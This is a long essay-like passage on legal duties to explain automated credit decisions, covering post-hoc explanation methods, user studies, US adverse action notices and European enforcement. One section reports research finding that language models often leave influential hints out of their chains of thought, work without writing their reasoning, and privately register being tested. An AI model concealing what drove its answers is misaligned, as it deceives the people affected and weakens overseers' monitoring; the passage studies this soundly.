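An engineer looking for faults in a bank's model can tolerate a lot of ambiguity in explanations because she runs several methods and the colleague who supplies the explanations wants her to succeed. *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts* (Bordt, Finck and colleagues, 2022), written by computer scientists, a lawyer and a philosopher, argues that applicants refused by the bank lack these advantages.

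 The applicant may use the explanation against the bank, so the bank would rather give her one that she can't contest. They call such situations *adversarial*. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. The law requires explanations so that people can contest decisions or do better next time, and only true explanations help with either.
2. A complicated model has no single true reason for a decision. Different methods and settings produce different accounts, and experts can defend many of them.
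3. The bank chooses among these accounts, and it has an interest in choosing the one that is hardest to contest.
4. An outsider can't show that the bank chose wrongly, because there is no correct explanation to compare it with.

Conclusion: post-hoc explanations can't do what the law wants when the two sides have opposing interests.

Their experiments mostly support the second step. On the German credit data, they found more than 100 different counterfactuals for each person. For one typical person, fewer than half of the counterfactuals that worked with boosted trees also worked with logistic regression, so the advice depends heavily on which model the bank uses. On a diabetes dataset, a linear regression and a random forest gave the same prediction in 94% of cases, but SHAP could explain the same prediction quite differently for each model. On breast cancer data, the SHAP explanations of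 a model that was 96% accurate were hard to tell apart from those of a model trained on random labels. Other researchers have deliberately produced misleading explanations, but the argument doesn't depend on that, because a bank that uses only standard methods can already choose among many explanations.

The argument is convincing for feature attributions but goes too far for counterfactuals, because an outsider who can run the model can detect a false counterfactual from the bank. The bank can still choose which of the hundred true ones to send.

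The interests of the two sides are also less opposed than Bordt and colleagues suggest. Banks make money by lending to people who repay, so a bank gains if a refused applicant learns how to become a safer borrower. Their interests clearly conflict when the real reason for the refusal is embarrassing or unlawful, which is unfortunately when the applicant most needs the truth.

### Language models that write their own reasons

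A bank could also give her application, covering letter and bank statements to a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots, and ask for a recommendation with reasons. Reasoning models write out their working, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. This text is itself an output and can leave out something that changed the answer, so it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached that answer.

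Researchers test whether a model's chain of thought reflects what influenced its answer by adding hints to questions. They ask a multiple-choice question twice, the second time with a hint, such as a remark that the user thinks the answer is C. If the model switches to C, the hint presumably influenced it, and the researchers check whether the chain of thought mentions the hint. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic did this with six kinds of hint. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), they found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it had used only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. The chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still omit something that influenced the answer.

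Young repeated the test on 12 models whose weights anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of the six kinds of hint, for a total of 41,832 runs. The disclosure rate, which is the share of hint-changed answers whose reasoning mentioned the hint, ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's family and training method predicted the rate better than its size did, which suggests that developers can improve it.

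In a bank, the hint might be a loan officer's note in the file saying that the applicant looks unreliable. The model could recommend refusing the loan and list only the applicant's debts and income as reasons, so she would never learn about the note. The closest equivalent in Young's tests is the hint that gives the user's opinion, which the models disclosed 53.9% of the time.

Using a keyword search, Young also found acknowledgements of the hint in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but in only about 28.6% of the final answers. This result matters even more for a letter to an applicant, because a bank would normally base the letter on the final answer. To give the applicant the real reasons, the bank would have to keep the chain of thought and examine it. These figures are rough, because keyword searches are crude and Young found that three ways of judging the same cases gave overall disclosure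 rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

Exam questions with planted hints are also quite different from loan decisions. Some researchers argue that even incomplete chains of thought can help people catch misconduct. That is reasonable for an auditor who searches thousands of them for signs of trouble, since she doesn't need every one to be complete. But a loan applicant has only the one for her own case, and she can't tell whether it is complete.

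Newer models may make this harder. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. It also reports that OpenAI found the chain of thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. A bank can learn less from what a model writes as the model becomes able to work out more without writing it down.

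### Reading the model's internals

Researchers can examine a model's *activations*, the numbers its units pass to one another as it processes an application, instead of relying on what the model writes. Lindsey's team at Anthropic spent years trying to break neural networks into parts that people can understand and describe how those parts work together. Complete success would have turned a black box into something like an interpretable model after training. In December 2026, Lindsey announced that the team had shifted its priorities towards work that can help with safety immediately or within 18 months, partly because researchers increasingly need to investigate misbehaviour by AI systems and may learn less from what the models write. Google DeepMind's team had moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering a year earlier, according to *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, a post by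 Smith and seven colleagues.

A newer approach translates activations into ordinary language. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two copies of a language model together. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more of the original information the description carried. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the researchers used this method to find cases in which the model's activations indicated that it was being tested, although it had not written this. The descriptions can also show that a model has inferred a user's gender or occupation from the context.

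A bank that used a language model would want to know about such inferences. If the model worked out an applicant's ethnicity from her covering letter, its activations might show this even if its written reasons didn't. But a model can represent a fact without using it in the decision, so the bank would still have to change the relevant details in the letter and see whether the recommendation changed.

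The descriptions may also be wrong. The training rewards good reconstructions, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't explicitly reward descriptions that are faithful or easy to interpret. They used other methods to corroborate their findings. Lindsey considers it increasingly urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy methods that inspect activations. The descriptions therefore don't seem ready to be the sole basis for a legal explanation. A bank also needs access to the activations, which it normally doesn't have if it rents a model over the internet.

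### Checking explanations, or avoiding the need

Defenders of black-box models can reply that a regulator could check counterfactuals by rerunning the model, and wouldn't have to check every letter. If 1% of a bank's counterfactuals were false, a random sample of 300 would include at least one of the false ones about 95% of the time. The bank would have to keep the applications and the exact version of the model it used, since a counterfactual that is true of one version may be false of the next. The same approach works for language models. The hint experiments rerun a model with one thing changed, and a regulator could do the same with the loan officer's note.

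Checking that an explanation is true doesn't stop the bank from choosing whichever true explanation is convenient. The law could limit that choice by prescribing the comparison. For example, a regulator could require every lender to compare refused applicants with the average approved applicant and to report the three nearest counterfactuals under a standard measure of distance. Bordt and colleagues object that no such choice is uniquely correct. But like a speed limit, the rule could still be useful, because it would stop each bank from picking the comparison that suits it.

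Courts and auditors can also demand access to the model, as the Court of Justice allows when a company claims trade secrecy. Bordt and colleagues think that an examiner who can run the model should ignore the bank's explanations, because she can choose her own test data and measure directly whether the model treats groups differently. This is good advice for the examiner, but explanations can still help the applicant, who can't run the model and has to decide whether to complain. Regulators who wait for complaints will miss the most successful false explanations, because the people who believe them don't complain. To catch these, regulators would need to audit banks at random, or collect letters from many applicants and look for inconsistencies.

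The remaining reply is to use an interpretable model, whose calculation is the explanation. Bordt and colleagues expect such models to be harder to manipulate, but they knew of no research that had tested this when the parties have opposing interests. The worked example gives some reason for caution. Its formula has only three weights, yet the bank could still make the missed payments appear to count against the woman, appear to count in her favour or disappear from its letter. An interpretable model doesn't prevent a misleading letter, but it makes one much easier to expose. The applicant can do this if she has the scorecard, and otherwise a regulator who obtains it can.

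## Experiments with people who receive explanations

A true explanation can still fail the person who receives it. Suppose the bank tells the woman that it refused her because of two missed payments, and a regulator who reruns the model confirms this. She may not understand the letter, or she may understand it and be unable to do anything with it. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell gave three reasons why she might want an explanation: to understand the decision, to contest it, or to get a better result next time. Technical tests can't show whether an explanation helps with any of these. Experiments with people can, but they measure different outcomes, which are easy to confuse:

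- *Satisfaction* means that she likes the letter, trusts the bank or feels fairly treated. Researchers usually measure this by asking people how far they agree with statements such as "I enjoyed the AI agent", which comes from the questionnaire in *Beyond Satisfaction* (2025).
- *Comprehension* means that she can correctly answer questions about the decision, for example whether one missed payment instead of two would have been enough.
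- *Successful contestation* means that she challenges a wrong refusal and the bank reverses it.

The law is mainly concerned with the last two. In *Meaningful XAI Based on User-Centric Design Methodology* (2023), a report for the Brussels research centre CERRE, Winston Maxwell and Bruno Dumas review the purposes of explanation in EU law and list contestability first among five. But they name perceived quality, satisfaction, trust and understanding as the measures of whether an explanation is meaningful, and none of these records whether anybody contested a decision.

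### Explanations with nothing in them

In a 1978 study, the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues asked 120 people at a library copier to let someone else go first. When that person had only five pages to copy, 60% agreed without being given a reason, and 94% agreed if the person said they were in a rush. But 93% also agreed if the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of everyone at a copier.

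*The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems* (Eiband, Buschek and colleagues, 2019) looked for the same effect in a diet app. Thirty people chose meals for an imaginary mother who wanted to lose weight and disliked salad, but the app recommended a salad for lunch. Ten participants got no explanations, ten got real ones that mentioned calories and nutritional values, and ten got empty ones, such as the claim that the recommended meal was best "since it was calculated by the algorithm".

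| Group (ten people each) | Trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | Felt they understood how it processed the data | Chose the salad |
|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Empty explanation | 9 | 8 | 4 |
| Real explanation | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Eight people felt they understood the algorithm after empty explanations, compared with six after real ones. The groups were so small that this difference could easily be chance, and all the participants had a background in IT. But eight people reported understanding something that nobody had explained to them, so a feeling of understanding is poor evidence of comprehension. Eiband and colleagues recommend that researchers compare real explanations with empty ones as well as with no explanation.

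Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025), in *Not All Explanations are Created Equal*, made that comparison with about a hundred online workers who were learning two chess tactics. A program recommended moves during practice, and participants then solved test puzzles without help. Some participants read empty explanations, such as that a move was "the most advantageous". Others read useful ones, such as that the move forked the king and rook (attacked both at once). On the test, which rewarded speed and few mistakes, people who had read useful explanations scored about a quarter higher than those who had read empty ones. Yet the two groups were equally satisfied and rated the explanations similarly for helpfulness. A bank that surveyed applicants about its letters might therefore be unable to tell useful letters from empty ones.

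Shymanski and colleagues did not expect two of the results of their chess study. The useful explanations did not produce significantly better scores than no explanation. Empty explanations can raise trust, but people who got them were no more satisfied than people who got none. The researchers suspect that their interface annoyed participants by blurring the screen whenever an explanation appeared. They also discarded 44% of the test attempts as unfinished, too slow or too full of mistakes.

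According to Shymanski and colleagues, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues found in *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust* that explanations can make a system seem less accurate when they conflict with what users expect. This gives a bank an incentive to be vague. If its model refused an applicant for an odd reason, such as the time of day she applied, telling her the truth would make her trust the bank somewhat less, while a bland letter about "your overall profile" probably wouldn't.

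### Whether a refusal seems fair

Binns, Van Kleek and colleagues (2018), in *'It's Reducing a Human Being to a Percentage'*, tested four styles of explanation that might plausibly meet the GDPR's requirement of "meaningful information":

- *input influence*, which states how much each fact counted for or against the person
- *sensitivity*, which states how different each fact would have to be to change the result, much like a counterfactual
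- *case-based*, which describes a similar past customer and what happened to them
- *demographic*, which gives statistics for people of the same age, gender or occupation

In the main experiment, 325 people in the UK read about invented customers and employees who had been refused a loan, a promotion or cheap car insurance, or whose bank account had been frozen. Each participant saw only one style of explanation, or none. The style made little difference to how just they thought the decisions were. When another 65 people compared all four styles for the same person, clear differences appeared. They generally judged decisions with case-based explanations least fair, especially compared with sensitivity explanations. In earlier interviews with 19 people, one participant objected to judging a man by the records of others because "he isn't the same person". The same participant approved of a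 refusal that told a loan applicant how much more income he would have needed.

An applicant who gets a letter from only one bank is in the same position as the 325 participants, so the letter's style probably has little effect on how fair the refusal seems to her. If she applies to several lenders and can compare their letters, the style may matter more.

Participants who said they understood the process were also somewhat more likely to say that the person deserved the outcome (a correlation of 0.36). Binns and colleagues had not expected a strong link between the two. Since every decision in the study went against the person, explanations may make people more willing to accept a refusal, though a correlation can't establish this. If they do, whether an explanation helps or harms depends on whether the refusal was right.

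Being able to challenge a decision may improve perceived fairness more than receiving an explanation does. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) cites earlier research in which contestability made a procedure seem fairer, while human oversight had no detectable effect. This finding doesn't show that contestability makes a procedure fairer in practice, since a bank could offer an appeal that never succeeds.

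### Whether people understand the model

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports the largest experiments on comprehension. In four preregistered experiments, 3,800 online workers estimated apartment prices with the help of a model. The model was a linear formula with either two or eight features. Some participants could see the formula, and others saw only its predictions. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same apartments, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

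Participants who saw the two-feature formula were clearly the best at predicting what price the model would give. This is comprehension in a strict sense, and it supports the case for short, readable models. But they followed the model's predictions no more closely than people who saw an eight-feature black box, even though following them more closely would have made their own estimates more accurate.

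The researchers also included flats that the model overpriced. The formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms was much too high. In the first two experiments, people who could see the formula corrected this mistake less than people who couldn't. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the formula's numbers distracted people from the odd layout. In the third experiment, participants made their own estimates before they saw the model, and seeing the formula no longer made them worse at correcting the mistake. In the fourth, participants didn't make estimates first, and the effect returned, but it essentially disappeared among those who got a warning that the flat was unusual.

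These participants were doing a loan officer's job, so the results matter most for human oversight under the AI Act. A bank that gives its staff a readable scorecard should probably have them form their own view of an application first, or flag the unusual ones. The refused applicant is in a better position in one respect, because she has only one case to consider and already knows what is unusual about it.

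Explanations of single recommendations can also lead people to rely too much on a model. *A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) describes a study by Bansal and colleagues with over 1,500 participants, in which explanations made people more likely to accept a model's recommendations, including wrong ones. The same review reports a study of 100 people in which longer explanations slowed readers down and left them less satisfied.

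Experts also have trouble with explanations. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020) gave 11 data scientists a dataset with planted faults and a model trained on it. Some worked with an additive model, and others used SHAP to explain boosted trees. On average, they noticed 2.5 of the six problems the researchers were looking for, but rated their confidence in their understanding of the charts at 5.6 out of 7. The researchers had changed the age of some high earners to 38, which produced a strange spike in the chart. One participant saw the spike and didn't know the reason for it, but concluded that it "makes sense".

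Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 data scientists. About half saw charts with the feature names rearranged so that the least important features appeared most important. These participants were less confident that the model was reasonable, but few of them wrote down any suspicion, and they rated the model about as ready for use as the others did. People who used the additive model read their charts more accurately and with less effort than people who used SHAP, and they were more sceptical of the rearranged charts. This is some of the better evidence that interpretable models help the people who work with them, although the study compared only two software packages.

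Applicants have neither this training nor these tools. Studies set in lending have begun to examine what non-experts understand, but some rely on self-reports. In *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), people judged loan applications with an AI system's help and reported different levels of understanding for counterfactual and feature-based explanations. *Explanation Navigator* (2026) has a stronger design because it scores the accuracy of 316 people's answers and separately asks whether the explanation was easy to understand. Only 61 of the participants claimed more than "some" knowledge of credit applications, so the group is probably more like ordinary applicants than Kaur's data scientists are.

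### Whether anyone contests successfully

Suppose the bank wrongly recorded one of the woman's payments as missed. An ideal experiment would give many people a wrong refusal like hers, send them different letters, and count how many got the refusal reversed. None of the experiments described here did this. Yurrita (2023), in *Generating Process-Centric Explanations to Enable Contestability in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, complained that most studies treat explanations as ends in themselves rather than relating them to the right to contest. The experiments since then have still mostly measured satisfaction and comprehension.

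Understanding an explanation may not be enough to contest a decision. A counterfactual such as "with no missed payments, you would have got the loan" is advice about the next application. To contest the refusal, an applicant needs to know whether the bank's records are right and whether it was entitled to use them. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) therefore examines how far counterfactuals help people challenge decisions. *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability* (2026) concludes that explanations alone do not satisfy the GDPR's right to contest. It holds decision-makers responsible for the accuracy of the data they feed into the algorithm, and questions whether they should automate a decision if they can't support people who want to contest it. These arguments concern the content of explanations and don't show how real applicants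 behave.

The closest evidence on outcomes comes from court and regulatory cases. In *Beyond Explanation*, Stewart (2026) collected 168 disputes about algorithmic decisions from 2012 to 2025, in areas including credit, employment and public benefits. He recorded how well the organisation had explained itself and whether the people affected obtained evidence about the system, such as its inputs and outputs or data on comparable cases. He counted a case as a success if those people won a judgment, an injunction, a favourable regulatory finding or a settlement of at least $50,000.

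| Quality of the explanation | Successes with access to evidence | Successes without access |
|---|---|---|
| Specific factors with weights or thresholds | 34 of 36 | 0 of 4 |
| General factors only | 34 of 37 | 1 of 5 |
| No real explanation | 33 of 35 | 0 of 4 |

Stewart concludes that access to evidence matters far more than the explanation. He cites Eric Loomis, who challenged the use of a COMPAS score in his sentencing in Wisconsin. Loomis couldn't check how the software had weighted the inputs, and he lost. By contrast, the American employment regulator could compare the results of many people who had applied for jobs at iTutorGroup. The regulator showed that the hiring software filtered out older people, and won a settlement of $365,000.

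The figures are weaker than they look. Stewart himself says that the data can't show that access causes success, because lawyers tend to take cases they can prove and judges may be more likely to order disclosure in strong cases. He coded all the cases alone, and his tables give slightly different numbers of resolved cases without access. When it was unclear whether claimants had access, he looked at whether they could make specific claims about the system, so a vague and badly prepared case was more likely to be counted as one without evidence. Over 90% of people with evidence succeeded whatever the organisation had told them, so a good explanation could have raised their success rate only slightly.

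Litigation also misses the stage at which a letter probably matters most. An applicant who doesn't suspect an error won't complain, so her case won't appear among the disputes. A good explanation might prompt her to check her payment record and call the bank, which could correct the error in a week, while a soothing one might stop her from checking. Court records don't show how often either happens.

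### Who took part, and what they could lose

| Study | Participants | What they did | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eiband and colleagues | 30 people with IT backgrounds | Chose meals for an imaginary mother | Nothing |
| Shymanski and colleagues | About 100 online workers | Solved chess puzzles | A bonus for solving test puzzles |
| Binns and colleagues, online | 390 adults in the UK | Judged decisions about invented people | Nothing |
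| Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues | 3,800 online workers | Estimated apartment prices | Nothing beyond flat pay of $1 to $2.50 |
| Kaur and colleagues | 11 and 197 data scientists | Checked a model of incomes | Little beyond a small reward for taking part |

None of the participants in these experiments had actually been refused anything. People facing a real refusal might read an explanation more carefully than people paid to imagine one, or less carefully because they are upset. Binns and colleagues point out that their participants could not appeal or ask for a human review, and that the explanations they read did not come from a real model. The other studies used simple models. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues used a linear formula with a few weights, so their results may not apply to post-hoc explanations of a neural network.

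Researchers can add stakes without refusing anyone a real loan. In *Understanding Decision Subjects' Engagement with and Perceived Fairness of AI Models* (2024), participants play small business owners who apply to an AI model for loans. Each application has a cost, and participants earn a reward if they are approved. They can also spend resources on improving their qualifications, without knowing whether it will work. A similar game could test whether an explanation helps people choose improvements that change the outcome next time.

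### Abolish the duty, or make it more exact?

A critic of explanation duties can make a good case from these experiments. People can come to trust a system after reading an empty explanation and accept bad advice after reading a real one. Even data scientists rationalise charts that should worry them. If a bank's explanation letter mainly reassures people, the law may be helping the bank avoid complaints. Maxwell and Dumas, who support explanation duties, also warn that explanations can make users complacent, and say that the GDPR's transparency rules have sometimes become box-ticking exercises "disconnected from human cognitive realities". The critic would conclude that lawmakers should drop the letters and spend the money on audits.

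The other response is that hardly anyone designed these explanations for the people who receive them. Maxwell and Dumas find that most research on explainable AI has served data scientists. The law has given designers little guidance. *Two Means to an End Goal* (2025) points out that many legal texts don't specify whether explanations should be global or local, or come before or after the decision. State and colleagues suggest that, under the GDPR, an explanation should at least make clear how the model works and why it reached the decision. An explanation that doesn't would probably be inappropriate, because people couldn't use it to exercise their rights.

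The second response fits the evidence better. In the apartment experiments, the same formula did or didn't do harm depending on whether people first got a warning or made their own estimate, which suggests that the presentation was at fault. Abolishing the duty wouldn't get rid of empty explanations, because a bank could still send them voluntarily. But the critic is right that a duty a bank can meet by keeping its applicants satisfied could be worse than no duty at all.

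A more exact duty to explain could start from what the recipient needs. Maxwell and Dumas propose *user-centred design*, in which designers first establish who will read an explanation, what that person needs to do with it, and how much time and expertise they have. The designers then test the explanation with such people. In a letter to a refused applicant, the bank might list the data it used in a form she can check, name the facts that counted most against her, and tell her how to get a mistake corrected.

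Stewart would go further and let applicants test the model themselves. Within 30 days of a refusal, a person could submit up to 50 altered versions of her application to the version of the model that refused her. The limit is meant to stop people from mapping the whole model. In his example, a 58-year-old job applicant scores 0.42 when she needs 0.60. She changes her graduation year from 1991 to 2011, and the score rises to 0.71. The employer would then have to justify the difference. Our applicant could test her postcode in the same way, without relying on the bank to mention it. The idea is promising because the applicant chooses the comparison rather than the bank, but she may not know what to test.

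Regulators could compare these options before imposing one. They could give volunteers a refusal based on a file with one planted error, and pay those who get it corrected. One group would receive the bank's usual letter, a second a letter designed for applicants, a third access to the model, and a fourth a letter with no explanation. Some files should contain no error, because an explanation is of little use if it prompts everyone to complain, whether or not their file is wrong.

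## What companies do when they must give reasons

American lenders have had to give reasons for refusing credit since the 1970s, longer than other companies have had a similar duty. Two federal laws impose this duty. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) of 1974 forbids discrimination in lending. Congress amended it in 1976 to require reasons, partly because lenders that must state their reasons find it harder to hide unlawful ones. The Fair Credit Reporting Act (FCRA) of 1970, which is closer to a privacy law, regulates the agencies that compile people's credit histories and the lenders that use those histories.

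A lender that refuses a loan must send the applicant an *adverse action notice*, normally within 30 days of receiving her application. Under Regulation B, which implements the ECOA, the notice must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. Saying that she fell short of the lender's minimum score isn't enough. If the lender relied on a credit report, the FCRA entitles her to the name of the agency, a free copy of the report and a chance to dispute errors. If the lender relied on a credit score, the notice must also give the score and the factors that lowered it most, usually no more than four, in order of importance. Both laws apply whether or not a human took part in the decision, so American lenders could never avoid them by involving one, as companies in Europe could when rules covered only decisions based "solely" on automated processing.

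### From a scorecard to ranked reasons

A *reason code* is a standard phrase attached to a feature, such as "length of residence". To choose the codes, the lender has to work out which features lowered the applicant's score most, which depends on whom it compares her with. Under the official commentary on Regulation B, the lender may compare her points for each feature with the average for applicants who only just passed or the average for all applicants. It then subtracts her points from the average and lists the largest shortfalls first.

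On the scorecard from the worked example, the woman has 10 points and needs 40. The averages below are invented:

| Feature | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed payments | −36 | −12 | 24 | −9 | 27 |
| Income | 40 | 44 | 4 | 46 | 6 |
| Years at address | 6 | 8 | 2 | 14 | 8 |
| Total | 10 | 40 | 30 | 51 | 41 |

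If the lender compares the applicant with people who barely passed, the first reason is her missed payments and the second is her income. If it compares her with all applicants, the second reason becomes her short time at her address. Either list would be acceptable, so some of the ambiguity that troubles researchers in explainable AI remains. But the lender can't leave out the missed payments by comparing her with an otherwise identical applicant who earns 70,000 euros. American regulators had limited the choice of comparison long before anyone applied Shapley values to loans.

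The notice contains much less information than the table. The lender may write "length of residence" without saying whether she has lived there for too short a time, and it doesn't have to disclose how many points she lost on each factor or what would have been enough. She would know to check her payment record, but not whether getting one of the two missed payments corrected would get her the loan.

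### Did the duty shape the models?

Scorecards predate the duty to give reasons. The company now called FICO sold its first credit scoring system in 1958, when a clerk could add up the points by hand. The duty probably helped keep scorecards in use, but so did American bank supervisors, who expect lenders to document and validate their models, which is easier when a model fits on a page.

A clearer trace of the duty is the *monotonic constraint*, a rule that a feature may push the score in only one direction. Suppose the bank trains boosted trees on its past loans, and the few borrowers with four missed payments repaid more often than those with three. Perhaps the bank had lent to people with four missed payments only if everything else about them was excellent. The model could then learn that a fourth missed payment improves the score. An applicant with three would get a notice that blamed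 her missed payments, although one more would have helped her. To prevent this, the developer requires that

f(m + 1, r) ≤ f(m, r)

for every number of missed payments m and every combination r of the other features, where a higher f is better for the applicant. Popular programs for boosted trees have a setting that does this, and in a neural network the developer can restrict the signs of the weights. Equifax, one of the three large American credit agencies, introduced a constrained neural network for credit scoring in 2018 and advertised its ability to produce reason codes. The data for the FICO challenge came with a list of the direction in which each feature should move the risk.

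Lenders seem to build some models differently because they have to give reasons. Preventing some weights from being negative makes the reasons sensible, but it doesn't make a model with 12,301 weights any easier to follow. Lenders also have other motives for this constraint. A score that rises with missed payments would embarrass a bank in front of its supervisor, and if that pattern is just noise in the records, removing it may improve the predictions.

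### The two circulars on complex algorithms

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), a federal agency with the power to sue, announced in a press release that companies must give specific reasons for refusing credit even if they use complex algorithms (CFPB, 2022). According to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Circular 2022-03*, the agency applied this even to models so opaque that the lender can't accurately identify its own reasons. In a footnote to its circular, the agency warned that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that a lender must be able to validate them, which may not be possible with less interpretable models. This warning is close to Goodman and Flaxman's argument.

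The second circular, from September 2023, concerned the sample form of common reasons that accompanies Regulation B. The CFPB said it was unlawful for a lender to tick the closest reason on the form if that reason was not the real one or was too vague. For example, if a lender reduced someone's credit because of where they shopped, "purchasing history" would not be enough.

The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, and its *Withdrawn Guidance* page still listed them as withdrawn in June 2026. The withdrawal notice, CFPB (2025), covered dozens of documents and gave general reasons, chiefly that agencies should bind the public through regulations and individual cases instead of guidance. The notice did not change the ECOA or Regulation B, which still require specific reasons. In *CFPB Withdraws Guidance Documents* (2025), the law firm Venable advises companies to show how their policies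 match the law itself, and expects enforcement and private lawsuits to continue. A lender with a model it can't explain therefore still runs a legal risk, but no longer has an official federal view on whether post-hoc explanations are good enough.

### What European companies answered

European companies have had much less practice at giving reasons. In *An empirical investigation of the right to explanation under GDPR in insurance*, Dexe, Ledendal and Franke (2020) had customers ask seven insurers, which together held at least 90% of the Swedish home insurance market, how they set their premiums. The answers took quite different forms, including lists of factors, worked examples and descriptions of the logic. In *Explaining automated decision-making* (2022), Dexe, Franke and colleagues repeated the exercise with 26 insurers in Denmark, Finland, the Netherlands, Poland and Sweden, and again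 found shortcomings and omissions. The researchers suggest that differences between language versions of the GDPR may have led companies to interpret the duty differently.

Insurers have long set prices with fairly simple statistical formulas, so these vague answers are more likely to have come from caution, or from a customer service department that had never seen such a request, than from models the insurers couldn't explain. A premium may also fall outside Article 22, in which case the insurer didn't have to provide the information. Both studies were done before the Court of Justice ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet* on what an explanation has to contain.

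When companies refused outright to give reasons, some people sued. In March 2021 the Amsterdam District Court ordered the taxi app Ola to explain the logic of a fully automated decision about its drivers. van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2021) describe this as the first time a Dutch court recognised a right to such an explanation. Drivers for Ola and its rival Uber, supported by the campaign group Worker Info Exchange, appealed for more, and on 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three cases largely in their favour.

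In one case, summarised in WageIndicator's *April 2023*, drivers asked how Uber matched them with passengers, set prices in advance and calculated their average ratings. In another, Ola's drivers asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile", according to a companion WageIndicator summary. In the third and most serious case, Uber had deactivated drivers' accounts for alleged fraud and, according to WageIndicator, had not contacted them personally before they lost their income.

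The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre lists the decisions that the court counted as automated: assigning rides, calculating prices, rating drivers, scoring them for fraud and deactivating their accounts. Uber said that its staff had reviewed the deactivations, but the court considered the review little more than symbolic. It also rejected the companies' argument from trade secrecy, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights* (2023). (A court would now have to weigh the secret against the driver's interest, as the Court of Justice has since required.)

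Uber did not comply, and in October 2023 the court ordered it to pay 584,000 euros in penalties, plus 4,000 euros for each further day it failed to comply, over the deactivation of two drivers in Portugal and the United Kingdom. A readable fraud model would have made the explanation easier to write, but nothing suggests that Uber had trouble writing it. A company that suspects fraud has a reason not to tell the suspect how it detects fraud, whatever kind of model it uses.

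### Two fines over credit cards

German regulators have fined two financial companies in cases much like the loan applicant's. Berlin's data protection authority fined Deutsche Kreditbank 300,000 euros on 31 May 2023, according to Enforcement Tracker. The bank's software had rejected a customer's credit card application although he had a good credit history and a high income. When he asked why, he got only general remarks about scoring. The bank refused to give him comprehensible information about the reasons, according to *Data protection supervisor imposes 550,000 euros in fines*.

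The Hamburg authority announced a larger fine in *Zwischenbilanz 2025* (2025), of 492,000 euros against an unnamed financial company. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers despite their good credit, and the company had not answered them adequately when they asked for reasons. It accepted the fine. The head of the authority, Thomas Fuchs, said that an organisation whose software decides about people must be *able* to explain the main reasons. Taken strictly, that would require organisations to design the software so that its decisions can be explained.

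In practice the authority demanded less. It reduced the fine considerably because the company had worked hard to improve how it handled customers' rights, and it did not mention any change to the model. The Berlin bank also got credit for improving its processes. A sensible company in this position would write better letters and train the people who send them. Regulators have a harder time seeing whether the new letters accurately describe how the software makes decisions, and neither authority reported testing this.

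### Whom companies build explanations for

Companies that use explanation tools mostly use them internally. Bhatt, Xiang and colleagues interviewed about fifty people at about thirty organisations for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2020). Most of the explanation tools in use helped the company's own machine learning engineers debug models, and few were for the people the models affected. Hong, Hullman and Bertini interviewed 22 practitioners for *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020), and likewise describe interpretability mainly as something people inside a company need from one another as they build, check and approve a model. The more recent interviews by Krishna and colleagues were also with data scientists.

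This fits the history of the methods, since LIME was originally meant for people looking for faults in a classifier. The law may still have had an effect. An engineer who finds that a lending model relies on postcodes may remove the feature, which helps applicants even if they never receive an explanation. People who agree to be interviewed about explainability probably work at companies that care about it, and few would volunteer that their employer sends customers misleading reasons. The two studies from 2020 also predate every ruling and fine described here.

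American lenders are an exception because they must give reasons to outsiders every day. They had procedures for this decades before the new tools arrived.

### SCHUFA rebuilds its score

The companies fined or sued in Europe could comply by changing what they told people. SCHUFA, the German credit agency, changed its model, so it is the closest case to a direct test of the claim that privacy law makes interpretability a design requirement.

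SCHUFA's old system calculated six industry scores from more than 250 criteria, over 100 of them partly hard to explain, according to slides by the law professor Katrin Blasek, *Umbruch in der Score-Welt* (2025). Someone who asked for her data might learn that she had a "basic score" of 99.62% and that SCHUFA used logistic regression, but not which facts had counted or how much. SCHUFA's chief executive, Tanja Birkholz, admitted that the basic score played no real part in lenders' decisions, as heise online's *NextGen Scoring* reports. SCHUFA had more than 50 scores, counting the versions made for particular transactions and customers.

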